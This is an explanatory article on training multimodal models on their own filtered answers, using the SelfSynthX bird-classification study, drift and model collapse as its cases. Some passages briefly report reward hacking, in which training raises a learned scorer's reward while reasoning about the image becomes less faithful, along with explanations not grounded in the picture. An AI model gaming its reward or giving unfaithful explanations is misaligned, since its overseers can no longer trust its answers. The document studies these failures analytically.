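# Training multimodal models on their own filtered answers: improvement, drift and the checking of explanations

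## How a model is trained on its own answers, and what can drift

A multimodal model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a bird and a question about its species, it writes a name and, on request, a reason. To specialise such a model, developers train it further on examples, each consisting of an image, a question and a good answer. Good answers are expensive when people write them, so a growing number of developers have the model write its own. They discard the bad ones by some rule, train the model on the rest and repeat the process. These answers are called self-synthesised data because the model being trained, or an earlier version of it, wrote them.

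In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and placed 340 in the category where a model's output is used to update its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They found that the gains in this category are real and persist, but they treat eventual collapse as the default outcome unless developers design systems to prevent it.

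### One photograph, four steps

For example, a training set might contain only a photograph of a male blue grosbeak and a human's label, "Blue Grosbeak". The blue grosbeak is a North American songbird, and the male has deep blue plumage, two chestnut bars on the wing and a thick bill.

1. Generate. The model receives the photograph with a question such as "What bird is this, and why?" and writes ten answers. Six name the blue grosbeak, three the indigo bunting (a smaller blue bird with plain wings) and one the eastern bluebird.
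2. Filter. A rule decides which answers enter the training data. If the rule is that the label must appear in the answer, six survive, and a further rule may pick the best of the six.
3. Fine-tune. The developer trains the model on the surviving answer, along with the survivors for thousands of other photographs.
4. Repeat. The newly trained model gets the same photographs and writes ten fresh answers to each.

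One pass through generating, filtering and fine-tuning is a round. Papers also call it an iteration, a generation or a cycle.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The model writes token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the target answer. For an image $X$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

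$$\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid X, q, y^{<i}),$$

where $y^i$ is the $i$-th token, $y^{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it and $\theta$ for the weights. Developers usually freeze the vision encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers, and adjust only the parts behind it. This has a consequence for explanations. If the encoder does not register the chestnut wing bars, fine-tuning can still teach the language part to write "chestnut wing bars" whenever it has written "Blue Grosbeak".

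The ten answers differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several answers to one question and keeps only those that pass the filter, or only the one with the highest score. Even a correct answer that the model rarely produces can then be used for training. A model that names the grosbeak correctly one time in ten has about a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten tries.

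Preference optimisation puts the rejected answers to use as well. It trains on pairs, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the other less likely. In the common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid X, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid X, q)}.$$

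Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. The model can learn any consistent difference between the two, so if the preferred answers also tend to be longer, it also learns to write longer answers. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that several early self-improving multimodal systems built such pairs from the model's own output.

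### Why developers use self-written answers and avoid reward models

The first reason is the cost of annotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cognition and Explainability of Multimodal Foundation Models with Self-Synthesized Data*, worked among other things with CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Writing down the typical features of each of its 200 species is a manageable job. Recording which of those features are visible in each of the 5,994 training photographs means that somebody who knows birds has to look at every one. The bare labels are free, but they contain no explanation to learn from, and they invite shortcut learning, in which a model picks up some accidental companion of the species, such as a typical background. (The method of Shi and colleagues goes by the name of its code, SelfSynthX.)

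Human judgments about which of two answers is better cost money too. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* that such judgments also become obsolete as models advance and new tasks arise.

For text, the usual filter is a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a quality score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to train one on human preferences. The loss has the same form as the DPO loss above, except that $s(y)$ is now the reward model's score.

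Shi and colleagues did not use a reward model because they judged that reliable ones for images were lacking. That is somewhat less true now. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) explains that VL-RewardBench, a standard test, contains 1,247 pairs of answers, and that *accuracy* on it is the share of verdicts that match human preference. Guessing would score 50%. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 65.8% and three dedicated reward models, each with 7 billion parameters, at 50.2%, 66.2% and 73.0%. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports 75.2% for its best model, and 85.6% on another test, Multimodal RewardBench. The better models now beat chance by a wide margin but still get about a quarter of the VL-RewardBench pairs wrong.

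A good benchmark score may not show that a scorer is reliable. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two scorers on separate halves of the same data. The two tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination, that is, text about things absent from the image. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that reward models for robots score the same movement differently when the experimenter rephrases the goal, and that this instability also affects which of several candidates they pick as best.

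A model trained against a learned scorer can also game it by finding answers that the scorer overrates. Chen and colleagues summarise the known pattern for text models, in which, with enough optimisation against any learned scorer, true quality peaks and then falls while the score keeps rising. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem in multimodal models of 2 to 32 billion parameters and describes training that raises the reward while reasoning about the image becomes less faithful.

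### Four filters that do without a reward model

The simplest filter is label match, which passes an answer if it contains the label that a person gave the photograph. It reliably checks the name of the bird but nothing else in the answer, so a response that reaches "Blue Grosbeak" by citing a crest the bird doesn't have passes as easily as one that mentions the wing bars. Reasoning models trained on text have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues note that filtering by the final answer lets in lucky guesses with wrong reasoning.

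A similarity filter scores how similar the answer is to a reference text. Software converts both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares their directions. Shi and colleagues combine such a filter with label match, and their reference for each photograph is a list of features selected as visible in it. This stage compares only text with text, so if the list wrongly includes a feature, answers that repeat the mistake score higher.

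Without labels or references, the developer can sample many answers to each question and treat the most common one as correct. Lin and colleagues do this for questions with short answers, and only use a question if at least five of the sampled answers are identical. They also tried a variant with the true labels, which is a form of label match. *EvoLMM* (2025) describes a graded version in which two matching answers out of five earn a partial reward. In the grosbeak example, the method works when six answers are "grosbeak" and three are "bunting". If the model mistakes most grosbeaks for buntings, the same rule selects the wrong answer and training reinforces it.

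The last option is a fixed outside scorer such as CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to measure how well a text fits a picture. Unlike similarity or agreement, CLIPScore takes the image itself into account, but it can be coarse. When Shi and colleagues used it to pick the four most relevant features in photographs of six bird species, only about 55% of its picks matched those of human experts. The term "reward-model-free" means only that nobody trained a scorer specifically to rate answers, so a method with that label may still rely on the judgment of a trained network such as CLIP.

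Chen and colleagues rank the signals used for self-improvement, from highest to lowest, as proof checkers, program tests, learned judges, and a model's own confidence and self-agreement. They observe that self-improvement tends to be stronger with higher-ranked signals, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. In this ranking, label match probably belongs near program tests, because it is reliable but only about one narrow thing. CLIPScore probably belongs among the learned judges, and agreement at the bottom. A similarity filter is only as reliable as the source of its reference.

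Dropping the reward model does not remove the reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on selected answers amounts to maximising

$$\sum_{\tau} \mu(\tau)\, R(\tau) \log \pi(\tau),$$

where $\mu(\tau)$ is the frequency of answer $\tau$ in the generated data, $R(\tau)$ its reward and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the model in training gives it. A pass-or-fail filter is the case where $R$ is 1 for every answer kept and 0 for every other. The developer is therefore still optimising a stand-in for quality, and anything that happens to go along with passing will spread.

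Suppose, for example, that 30% of the model's answers mention birdsong. The label filter has no rule about song, but 60% of these answers pass it, compared with 40% of the others, perhaps because the model learned species names and descriptions from the same texts. Answers that mention song then make up 39% of those that pass. If fine-tuning reproduces that mix and the pass rates hold, the share rises to 49% after the second round and 59% after the third.

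### Choices that decide how a loop behaves

Two training loops with the same filter can produce different models, depending for example on whether new answers replace the old ones or are added to them. In the algorithm that Shi and colleagues print, each round's answers are added to the existing set, so answers from the first round stay in the training data until the end. Lin and colleagues rebuild the set every round from the newest model's output. Adding to the set dilutes new errors with older answers, but it also keeps old errors in the training data.

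Developers also choose which weights to start from in each round. Both of these teams continue training the latest version of the model, but a developer could instead go back to the original weights each time and train those on the newest data. After such a restart, an error from an earlier round can return only through the data or because the original model already had it. Under continued training, the error also persists in the weights.

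The most important choice is probably which anchors to keep. An anchor is anything in the training loop that the model's own outputs cannot change, such as human labels. Shi and colleagues use the original general training data of their starting model, LLaVA-1.5, which they mix into the new examples. Venkatraman and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model and penalise divergence from it. At least for their smaller models, the weight of the penalty grows by 10% whenever the divergence exceeds a set limit and shrinks by 10% otherwise. Plain filtered fine-tuning has no such penalty, and *Agent Q* (2024) notes that the only limit on divergence there is an implicit one, the number of training rounds.

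An anchor constrains only the part of the model's behaviour that it checks. The label "Blue Grosbeak" keeps the bird's name fixed in every round, but everything the model writes after "because" can still drift. Chen and colleagues conclude that loops with no outside signal degrade, that no practical system has to run without one, and that nobody has yet worked out how little would be enough.

### Three kinds of drift

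Drift is an unintended change in behaviour that builds up over training rounds and that the filter does not stop. The model's answers can become less varied, its errors can grow, or its explanations can become less grounded in the image. Each needs its own measurement, because any one can get worse while the others hold steady and accuracy improves.

Sampling alone reduces the variety of a model's answers. Suppose 2% of the model's answers about a young male grosbeak mention its remaining brown feathers. Ten samples will contain no such answer 82% of the time, and if the developer keeps only one answer in ten, the remark will rarely reach the training data unless the filter selects for it. The next round's model will then tend to make the remark even less often. If this continues long enough, it becomes model collapse, in which a model repeatedly trained on model-generated data loses first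 its rare content and then its quality.

Error amplification occurs when the share of one particular error grows from round to round. This happens with birdsong in the example above and with the bunting under majority vote. It can happen even while the model's answers remain as varied as before. Confident mistakes are the most likely to be amplified. Chen and colleagues report research on self-rewarding training in which rewards tied to the model's confidence were systematically too high for the errors it was most confident about.

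The remaining kind of drift concerns the link between text and picture. An explanation is *grounded* if the features it states are present in the image, and *faithful* if it names what actually determined the model's answer. Shi and colleagues print an answer in which their trained model, asked for an explanation based on the visual content, identifies a bird as a blue grosbeak. The answer describes the blue plumage of males and the brown plumage of females, and mentions the species' "melodious songs". Much of this describes the species in general, and a song can't be seen in a photograph. The example shows the kind of explanation a label filter lets through, but establishing drift would require evidence that the share of such answers rises from round to round.

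*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes multimodal models that reach correct answers from language patterns without using the picture. Venkatraman and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself doesn't fix this problem or makes it worse, since its answers can agree just because certain words usually occur together. In one of their examples, a skateboard rests on a metal ledge, but models trained for agreement put it on a ramp. The effect they report is smaller than their argument suggests. In a model of 2 billion parameters, *EvoLMM*'s training lowered a caption score on the COCO photographs by 0.70 from a base of 21.54, about 3%. Venkatraman and colleagues are also promoting a rival method.

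That method does include a useful check, however. The model draws a box around an object, the software blurs the inside of the box, and the model earns the reward only if it reports the object as visible in the intact picture and absent from the blurred one. A model that answers "grosbeak" from habit would fail, because it would give the same answer for the blurred picture. The check tests only whether the model responds to the object's presence, not whether the wing bars in the explanation influenced its choice of name.

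## A classifier that writes its own explanations: the SelfSynthX experiment

SelfSynthX is a method for training a multimodal model to classify photographs and to justify each label with features visible in that photograph. Shi and colleagues tested it mainly on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters that did neither task well. It called a black-footed albatross a seagull because the bird was flying over the ocean, and it named the right breed for only 12.2% of Stanford Dogs, a standard collection of dog photographs.

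SelfSynthX aims for training answers that name the species and then only the features visible in the photograph. Labels alone would give the model no reasons to learn from, and answers that list every typical feature would teach it to mention black feet even when the feet are under water. The features typical of a species are its *label-level concepts*, and those judged visible in a particular photograph are its *image-level concepts*.

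### Finding the features in one photograph

In these experiments, GPT-4o generated the label-level concepts from a prompt asking for visual characteristics commonly associated with each species. Shi and colleagues call them expert-defined concepts, and human experts could supply them instead. For the black-footed albatross, the published list includes dark plumage, long narrow wings, white-tipped wings and tail feathers, a large hooked bill and small dark eyes.

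Next, the original LLaVA-1.5 describes each training photograph many times, with prompts to concentrate on the bird and leave out the background. Sampling with a lot of randomness makes the descriptions differ, so each can catch a different part of the bird, but they also contain different mistakes. Shi and colleagues' conference poster shows one description that gives the albatross "spectacles" and another that gives it "great puffy eyes".

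A text-embedding model called E5 then produces an embedding of every description and every concept. Let $\text{sim}(d,z)$ be the similarity in direction between description $d$ and concept $z$, with 1 for identical directions, and let

$$a(d,z) = e^{\,\text{sim}(d,z)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The smaller it is, the more a small difference in similarity counts. The *concept score* is

$$s(z) = \sum_{d \in D} \log \frac{a(d,z)}{a(d,z) + \sum_{d' \in \bar D} a(d',z)}.$$

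Here $D$ contains the descriptions of this photograph and $\bar D$ those of other photographs. The formula is called InfoNCE. Every fraction lies between 0 and 1, so every score is negative, and scores nearer zero are better. A concept scores well if it resembles the descriptions of this photograph much more than those of other photographs. A plainly visible feature can therefore score badly. Dark eyes might, for example, because descriptions of most birds mention them.

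The method keeps each concept whose score exceeds $\mu + \hat\beta\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the species' list and $\hat\beta$ sets the strictness. Because this threshold depends on the scores themselves, a photograph that shows none of the listed features will usually still be assigned some of them.

Suppose a photograph shows an albatross sitting on the water with its wings folded. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses four concepts, one description of the photograph, one description of another bird and $\tau = 0.1$. The similarities are invented.

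| Concept | Similarity to this photograph's description | Similarity to the other description | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.13 |
| Dark plumage | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| Long, narrow wings | 0.6 | 0.7 | −1.31 |
| White-tipped wings | 0.5 | 0.7 | −2.13 |

For the bill, the similarities differ by 0.2. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 2, so the score is $-\log(1 + e^{-2}) = -0.13$. The four scores have a mean of −0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.81. With $\hat\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is −0.57, and the bill and the plumage pass. With $\hat\beta = 1$, it is −0.16, and only the bill passes. Shi and colleagues do not report their values of $\hat\beta$ and $\tau$, so readers cannot tell how strict the selection was.

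Finally, the original LLaVA-1.5 receives a prompt with the correct label and the chosen concepts, and answers a question about the species. The published answer for the albatross mentions the large hooked bill, the dark eyes and the dark greyish-brown body. The first round ends with fine-tuning on one such answer per photograph.

### Choosing among answers in later rounds

From the second round on, the model has to name the bird itself. It gets the photograph and a question such as "What is the bird in this image? Please provide your reasoning", and it writes several answers. The software gives each answer $y$ an *answer score*:

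$$s'(y) = \sum_{z \in Z^*} \log \frac{a(y,z)}{a(y,z) + \sum_{z' \in Z,\; z' \notin Z^*} a(y,z')}.$$

$Z$ is the list of label-level concepts, and $Z^*$ is the subset chosen for this photograph. An answer scores well if it is closer to the chosen concepts than to the rest of the list.

The answer must also contain the correct label. Shi and colleagues write that they take the highest-scoring answer and discard it if the label is missing. If this is literally what they do, a photograph contributes nothing to a round when its highest-scoring answer names the wrong bird, even if several other answers were right. Checking the labels before comparing the scores would keep a correct answer from such a photograph, but the published description is unclear about which order the code follows.

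Two answers name the species in the earlier photograph of an albatross with folded wings. One cites the bill and the plumage, and the other cites the bill and white-tipped wings, which the photograph doesn't show. The chosen concepts are the bill and the plumage. If each answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the concepts it cites and 0.6 to those it leaves out, the accurate answer scores −0.48 and the inaccurate one −3.00, so the accurate one enters the training data.

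But this outcome depends on the list of chosen concepts, because the formula doesn't include the photograph. The image affects the scores only through descriptions that the original LLaVA-1.5 wrote before any fine-tuning. If those descriptions had wrongly mentioned white wing tips, and the selection had kept "white-tipped wings" instead of "dark plumage", the same two answers would have swapped scores and the inaccurate one would have won.

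### How often the chosen concepts are right

Shi and colleagues tested their concept selection on six bird species, using the same test as for CLIPScore. With 25 descriptions per photograph, 72.89% of the chosen concepts were among the four that human experts had marked as most relevant. GPT-4o, prompted to pick the four most probable concepts, reached 63.95%. LLaVA-1.5 reached only about 55% with the same kind of prompt, so comparing many of its descriptions worked much better than asking it directly. The choice of embedding model mattered less, as the method still reached 69.7% with BERT-Base, an older and smaller model.

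On average, then, about one chosen concept in four was not on the experts' list. If these mismatches were independent, all four concepts would be on the list for only 28% of photographs. However, the experts picked only the four most relevant features, and other features might also have been visible. The test measures disagreement with the experts, so the share of chosen concepts that were really absent from the photographs could be lower.

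A wrong concept affects every round of training. By the fourth round, the set can hold four answers about the same photograph, one written from the wrong list and three picked for their similarity to it. No step checks the photograph again to see whether the wing tips are white. It is unknown whether such errors become more common from round to round, because Shi and colleagues tested the selection only once and did not count false features across rounds.

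A much larger test was possible because the individual features of these birds are already annotated. *WISE* (2025), which presents a later method for classification with explanations, notes that every image in CUB-200 has 312 yes-or-no concept labels. Matching GPT-4o's phrases to those labels would take some work, but it would allow a test on all 200 species. *WISE* also addresses the problem during training. It first fine-tunes the model on questions about single concepts, to link each concept with what the picture shows, and then on explanations that combine several concepts.

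### What the two theorems establish

Shi and colleagues justify the method with two theorems about mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. The entropy $H(A)$ is the uncertainty in $A$, also in bits.

With $X$ as the content of the image and $D$ as a set of $n$ descriptions, the theorem about descriptions is that

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} I(D;Z) = I(X;Z).$$

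The theorem implies that, with enough descriptions, developers can select concepts using the text instead of the image. The proof assumes that the descriptions depend on the concept list only through the image, and that $I(D;X)$ approaches $H(X)$, which means that enough descriptions remove all uncertainty about the image. The theorem is correct under these assumptions, but the second already contains most of the conclusion.

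It is also doubtful, because all the descriptions come from one model. Additional descriptions only show more precisely what that model tends to write about a photograph. If LLaVA-1.5 mentions white wing tips in 60% of its descriptions of any dark seabird, the share settles at 60% as descriptions accumulate, whether the tips are white or not. More descriptions dilute accidental mistakes, which probably include the spectacles, but leave the mistakes that the model makes consistently.

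The team recognises that descriptions may contain hallucinations but assumes that most descriptions are accurate, and regards the test with bird experts as support for this. The test does show that more descriptions help, but precision peaked at 25 descriptions, with more than a quarter of the choices still missing from the experts' list. Mistakes shared across descriptions would produce such a ceiling, but so could errors in E5's similarities or in the threshold.

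Even if descriptions did determine the image completely, they could still be false. A model that always wrote "white" for black and "black" for white would satisfy the assumption, since anyone who knew about the swap could recover the colours. E5 would not correct for the swap, so it would match the descriptions to the wrong concepts.

The other theorem concerns the whole procedure. Shi and colleagues want to maximise the three-way mutual information between the image $X$, the answer $Y$ and the concepts $Z$, defined as $I(X;Y;Z) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y \mid Z)$. They claim that selecting concepts and then answers guarantees a minimum:

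$$I(X;Y;Z) \ge I(Y^*;Z^*) + I(X;Z^*) - I(Z^*;Z),$$

where the selection of concepts maximises $I(X;Z') - \beta I(Z';Z)$ over all subsets $Z'$ of $Z$, and $Y^*$ is the answer that shares the most information with the selected concepts.

The proof fails at the step that requires $H(Z) \le I(Z^*;Z)$. Because $Z^*$ is a part of $Z$, $I(Z^*;Z)$ equals $H(Z^*)$, which cannot exceed $H(Z)$. The step therefore holds only if selecting concepts discards no information, but the selection is meant to discard some.

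Three fair coin tosses $A$, $B$ and $C$ are enough for a counterexample. The image consists of $A$ and $B$, and the answer consists of $A$ and $C$. The two entries in the concept list are the result of $A$ and whether $B$ and $C$ differ.

1. Keeping only $A$ gives the selection rule a value of $1 - \beta$. Keeping both entries gives $1 - 2\beta$, keeping only the other entry gives $-\beta$, and keeping nothing gives 0. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the rule keeps only $A$.
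2. The right-hand side of the inequality is then $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.
3. On the left, the image and the answer share one bit, namely $A$, so $I(X;Y) = 1$. Someone who knows both concepts already knows $A$, but also knows whether $B$ and $C$ differ, and can therefore work out $C$ from $B$. So $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is 1 as well, and the left-hand side is 0.

The claimed inequality would require 0 to be at least 1. The claim that the two-step procedure is certain to capture a minimum amount of shared information depends on this theorem, but the experimental results do not.

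### Accuracy over four rounds

The experiments covered six datasets. Three contain everyday fine-grained categories: CUB-200 (birds), Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft models). The other three are medical or agricultural: PLD (plant diseases), HAM10000 (seven kinds of skin lesion) and a set of chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. For the X-rays, the team replaced LLaVA-1.5 with its medical version, LLaVA-Med. Each run lasted four rounds, and each round went through its training data twice.

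Shi and colleagues compared SelfSynthX with two other ways of fine-tuning the same model. One used only the labels, each placed in a fixed sentence such as "This is a picture of [label]." The other used general explanations, which a language model wrote from the label and the label-level concepts without seeing the photograph. The language model's prompt included the instruction "Act as if you can see the picture."

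An answer counted as correct if it contained the right label. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Labels only, rounds 1 to 4 | General explanations, rounds 1 to 4 | SelfSynthX, rounds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 2.69 | 73.42, 78.25, 79.94, 82.21 | 61.48, 72.23, 73.23, 73.06 | 80.24, 83.76, 84.69, 85.02 |
| Stanford Dogs | 12.20 | 82.73, 82.34, 84.03, 84.27 | 73.45, 77.89, 78.15, 76.55 | 85.29, 86.75, 86.86, 86.91 |
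| FGVC-Aircraft | 3.00 | 83.47, 87.28, 87.82, 87.73 | 72.13, 79.87, 82.45, 82.69 | 88.78, 90.91, 91.42, 91.99 |
| PLD | 0.00 | 89.38, 94.52, 94.29, 93.95 | 24.03, 25.27, 24.56, 24.90 | 75.96, 92.80, 96.59, 97.16 |
| HAM10000 | 1.62 | 77.28, 80.75, 82.49, 81.71 | 7.47, 8.83, 9.35, 8.45 | 79.37, 82.29, 83.69, 85.06 |
| Chest X-ray | 62.50 | 85.58, 89.10, 85.90, 89.58 | 62.50, 62.50, 62.98, 62.66 | 97.60, 96.31, 99.04, 98.72 |

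SelfSynthX is the most accurate method on all six datasets. It beats label-only training by 2.6 to 4.3 points on five of them and by 9.1 points on the chest X-rays. Training with general explanations gives lower accuracy than training on labels alone on every dataset. Adding explanations to the training data therefore does not improve accuracy by itself, and SelfSynthX's explanations may well be useful because they differ from image to image.

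The very low scores need caution because the measure requires the exact label. On PLD, LLaVA-1.5 got none of the 47,523 test images right before fine-tuning. Random guessing among the 37 categories would have done better, so the model was presumably not using the dataset's names for the diseases. Part of the large rise in the first round must come from learning those names. The same problem may affect the general explanations on HAM10000, where the final score of 8.45% is below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven categories. Shi and colleagues suspect that irrelevant information in the explanations impeded learning. Another possible cause is that the language model reworded some labels when it wrote the training answers.

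On the X-rays, the model before fine-tuning and the model trained on general explanations, in its first two rounds, all scored 62.50%, or 390 of the 624 test images. This suggests that each gave every patient the same diagnosis. SelfSynthX's drops on the X-rays are small, at eight images in the second round and two in the fourth.

### Where the gains come from

Accuracy rises in every round on five of the six datasets, as the abstract's phrase "progressively improves" suggests, but most of the improvement comes in the first round. In that round, the model trains on answers written with the correct label in the prompt and hasn't yet generated and filtered any of its own. On CUB-200, the first round raised accuracy by 77.6 points and the next three together by 4.8. The fourth round's gain of 0.33 points corresponds to 19 of 5,794 photographs, and Shi and colleagues give no error bars.

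Label-only training also improved with more rounds, and on some datasets it improved more than SelfSynthX. On CUB-200, it gained 8.8 points between the first and fourth rounds while SelfSynthX gained 4.8, so SelfSynthX's lead shrank from 6.8 points to 2.8. Label-only training also gained more on the aircraft and the X-rays, and the two gained nearly the same amount on the dogs. SelfSynthX gained clearly more only on HAM10000 and especially on PLD, where it started 13 points behind and finished 3 points ahead.

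Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to label-only training overfitting, or fitting the training images at the expense of new ones. The small declines of label-only training in the fourth round on the aircraft, the plants and the skin lesions fit this explanation, but its rise of 2.3 points on CUB-200 in the same round does not.

SelfSynthX may also have trained for longer than the baselines. If the team followed their printed algorithm, the training set grows by up to one answer per photograph each round. With two passes through the data per round, the model sees each photograph up to 20 times. A baseline with one fixed answer per photograph would see it only 8 times. The team report training the baselines under identical settings, but don't say whether those include the number of training steps. A useful extra run would have continued training on the first round's answers for equally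 long, without generating new ones.

To measure the effect of the filter, the team ran a version that trained the model on its single most probable answer without checking it. On CUB-200, this version went from 68.90% in the first round to 70.45% in the fourth. The team concludes that the filter plays a critical role. But this version was already 11.3 points behind SelfSynthX after the first round, and the published procedure does not apply the filter until the second round. The two runs must therefore also differ in something else, probably their initial training answers.

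A fairer comparison is how much each version improved after the first round. Without the filter, the gains were 1.6 points on CUB-200, 0.4 on the aircraft dataset, 0.5 on HAM10000 and 1.4 on PLD, all well below SelfSynthX's gains. On Stanford Dogs, both versions improved by about 1.6 points. So the filter probably helps, but it may do so only by removing answers with the wrong label. Testing whether the answer score also improves accuracy would require a run with answers chosen at random from the correctly labelled ones, which Shi and colleagues do not report.

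*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) makes a simpler comparison on a different task, using BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. After training on filtered examples of its own reasoning, BAGEL succeeded on 23% of the hardest of three levels of mathematical problems, compared with 16% after training on 5,000 unfiltered examples per level. Filtering also helped at the easier levels, though less.

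Most of what the models learned in SelfSynthX applied only to the subject they were trained on. After training on birds, LLaVA-1.5 identified 16.6% of dogs correctly, up from 12.2% before training. After training on dogs, it identified 86.9% of them correctly.

### Anchors, and how well they protect the model

SelfSynthX has unusually many anchors for a method of this kind. They include the human labels, LLaVA-1.5's original training data, GPT-4o's lists, the image-level concepts and E5. The last three do not change after the first round starts. Answers from the first round also make up at least a quarter of the self-synthesised data in the last round. Mathematical models of repeated self-training suggest that keeping old data in this way limits drift.

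Anchors also preserve mistakes. In one published answer, the model calls a Shih Tzu "a Tzu", presumably because the software that read the labels cut the breed's name at a hyphen. The shortened name appears in the first training answers and passes the label check in every later round. A developer could try to correct early errors in the image-level concepts by selecting them again each round with descriptions from the newest model. But the model's outputs would then influence the standard the filter uses to judge them, and the concepts would no longer be an anchor.

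Shi and colleagues tested general ability with MMMU, a collection of exam-style questions with images from many subjects. LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.56 before training. After four rounds of SelfSynthX, the scores were 35.00 for the birds, 34.56 for the dogs, 37.33 for the aircraft, 35.22 for PLD and 35.89 for HAM10000. The evaluation software did not support LLaVA-Med. These scores show little damage, but MMMU is not very sensitive to the loss of explanations. The label-only models scored between 34.67 and 35.67, even though they no longer gave any explanations when asked.

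Four further benchmarks gave mixed results. The appendix lists "overall improvements" of 1.1% to 12.9%, but these are roughly the sums of the relative changes on the four benchmarks, and the averages would be about a quarter as large. For the model trained on skin lesions, nearly all of the improvement comes from MME Cognition, which covers common-sense reasoning, arithmetic, translation and code. On SEED-Bench-2 Plus, which tests the reading of charts, maps and web pages, all five models got slightly worse, falling from 41.81 to between 40.14 and 41.78.

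The team never removed any of the anchors, so it is unclear which ones keep the training stable, or whether four rounds are enough for instability to appear.

### Follow-up work

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, although one would be fairly easy. Shi and colleagues have published their code, and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lists six models linked to the paper. One round on CUB-200 took 143 minutes. A replication with a newer model would be particularly informative, because LLaVA-1.5 was so poor at these tasks that it had a lot of room to improve.

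No one seems to have compared the concept filter with a trained judge either. *LLaVA-Critic* (2025), for example, presents an open multimodal model trained to score answers and explain its scores, which can also serve as a reward for training other models. Unlike the answer score, such a judge can take the photograph as input.

Later research has focused on whether written reasoning helps a model tell similar categories apart. *Fine-R1* (2026) proposes improving fine-grained recognition with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that long reasoning of this kind systematically lowers accuracy on such tasks, an effect it calls the "Cost of Thinking".

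The bird answers that Shi and colleagues publish all give the species first and the features afterwards, so the features can't influence the name in the same answer. If explanations are responsible for SelfSynthX's higher accuracy, they must work through what the model learns from them during training, rather than through reasoning it writes before naming the species.

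## What repeated self-training does in simple mathematical models

Four rounds of SelfSynthX are too few to show whether small errors die out, level off or keep growing. A mathematical model simple enough to solve can show what happens over hundreds of rounds. Its assumptions are also explicit, so it is easier to judge whether a result applies to a real multimodal model.

### Training without a filter

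In the simplest case, a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) stands in for the multimodal model. It has only a mean and a variance. Each round draws $n$ samples from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one. If the new variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, it comes out slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After $k$ rounds,

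$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 samples per round, about 60% of the variance is left after 50 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct the estimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Even so, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance of a single run tends to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to $n$. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a curve that loses 50% of its variance and then gains 50% ends with only 75% of the original. With $n = 100$, the median run retains about 60% of its variance after 50 rounds. The average over all runs is still 100%, because the variance has grown a lot in a few of them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such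 averages can hide collapse, since developers train only a few sequences of models.

The best-known theorem about this process, from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), is that the variance tends to zero with probability 1, while the curve's expected distance from the original grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of research on collapse, points out that these two results have different causes. The distance grows because each new mean misses the previous one by a random amount, so that after $k$ rounds the expected squared error is $k\sigma_0^2/n$. The part of the error due to the variance tends to twice the original variance, not to zero as the paper states, but the paper's argument only needs that part to stay finite. In any single run the mean eventually settles, because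 its steps shrink along with the variance.

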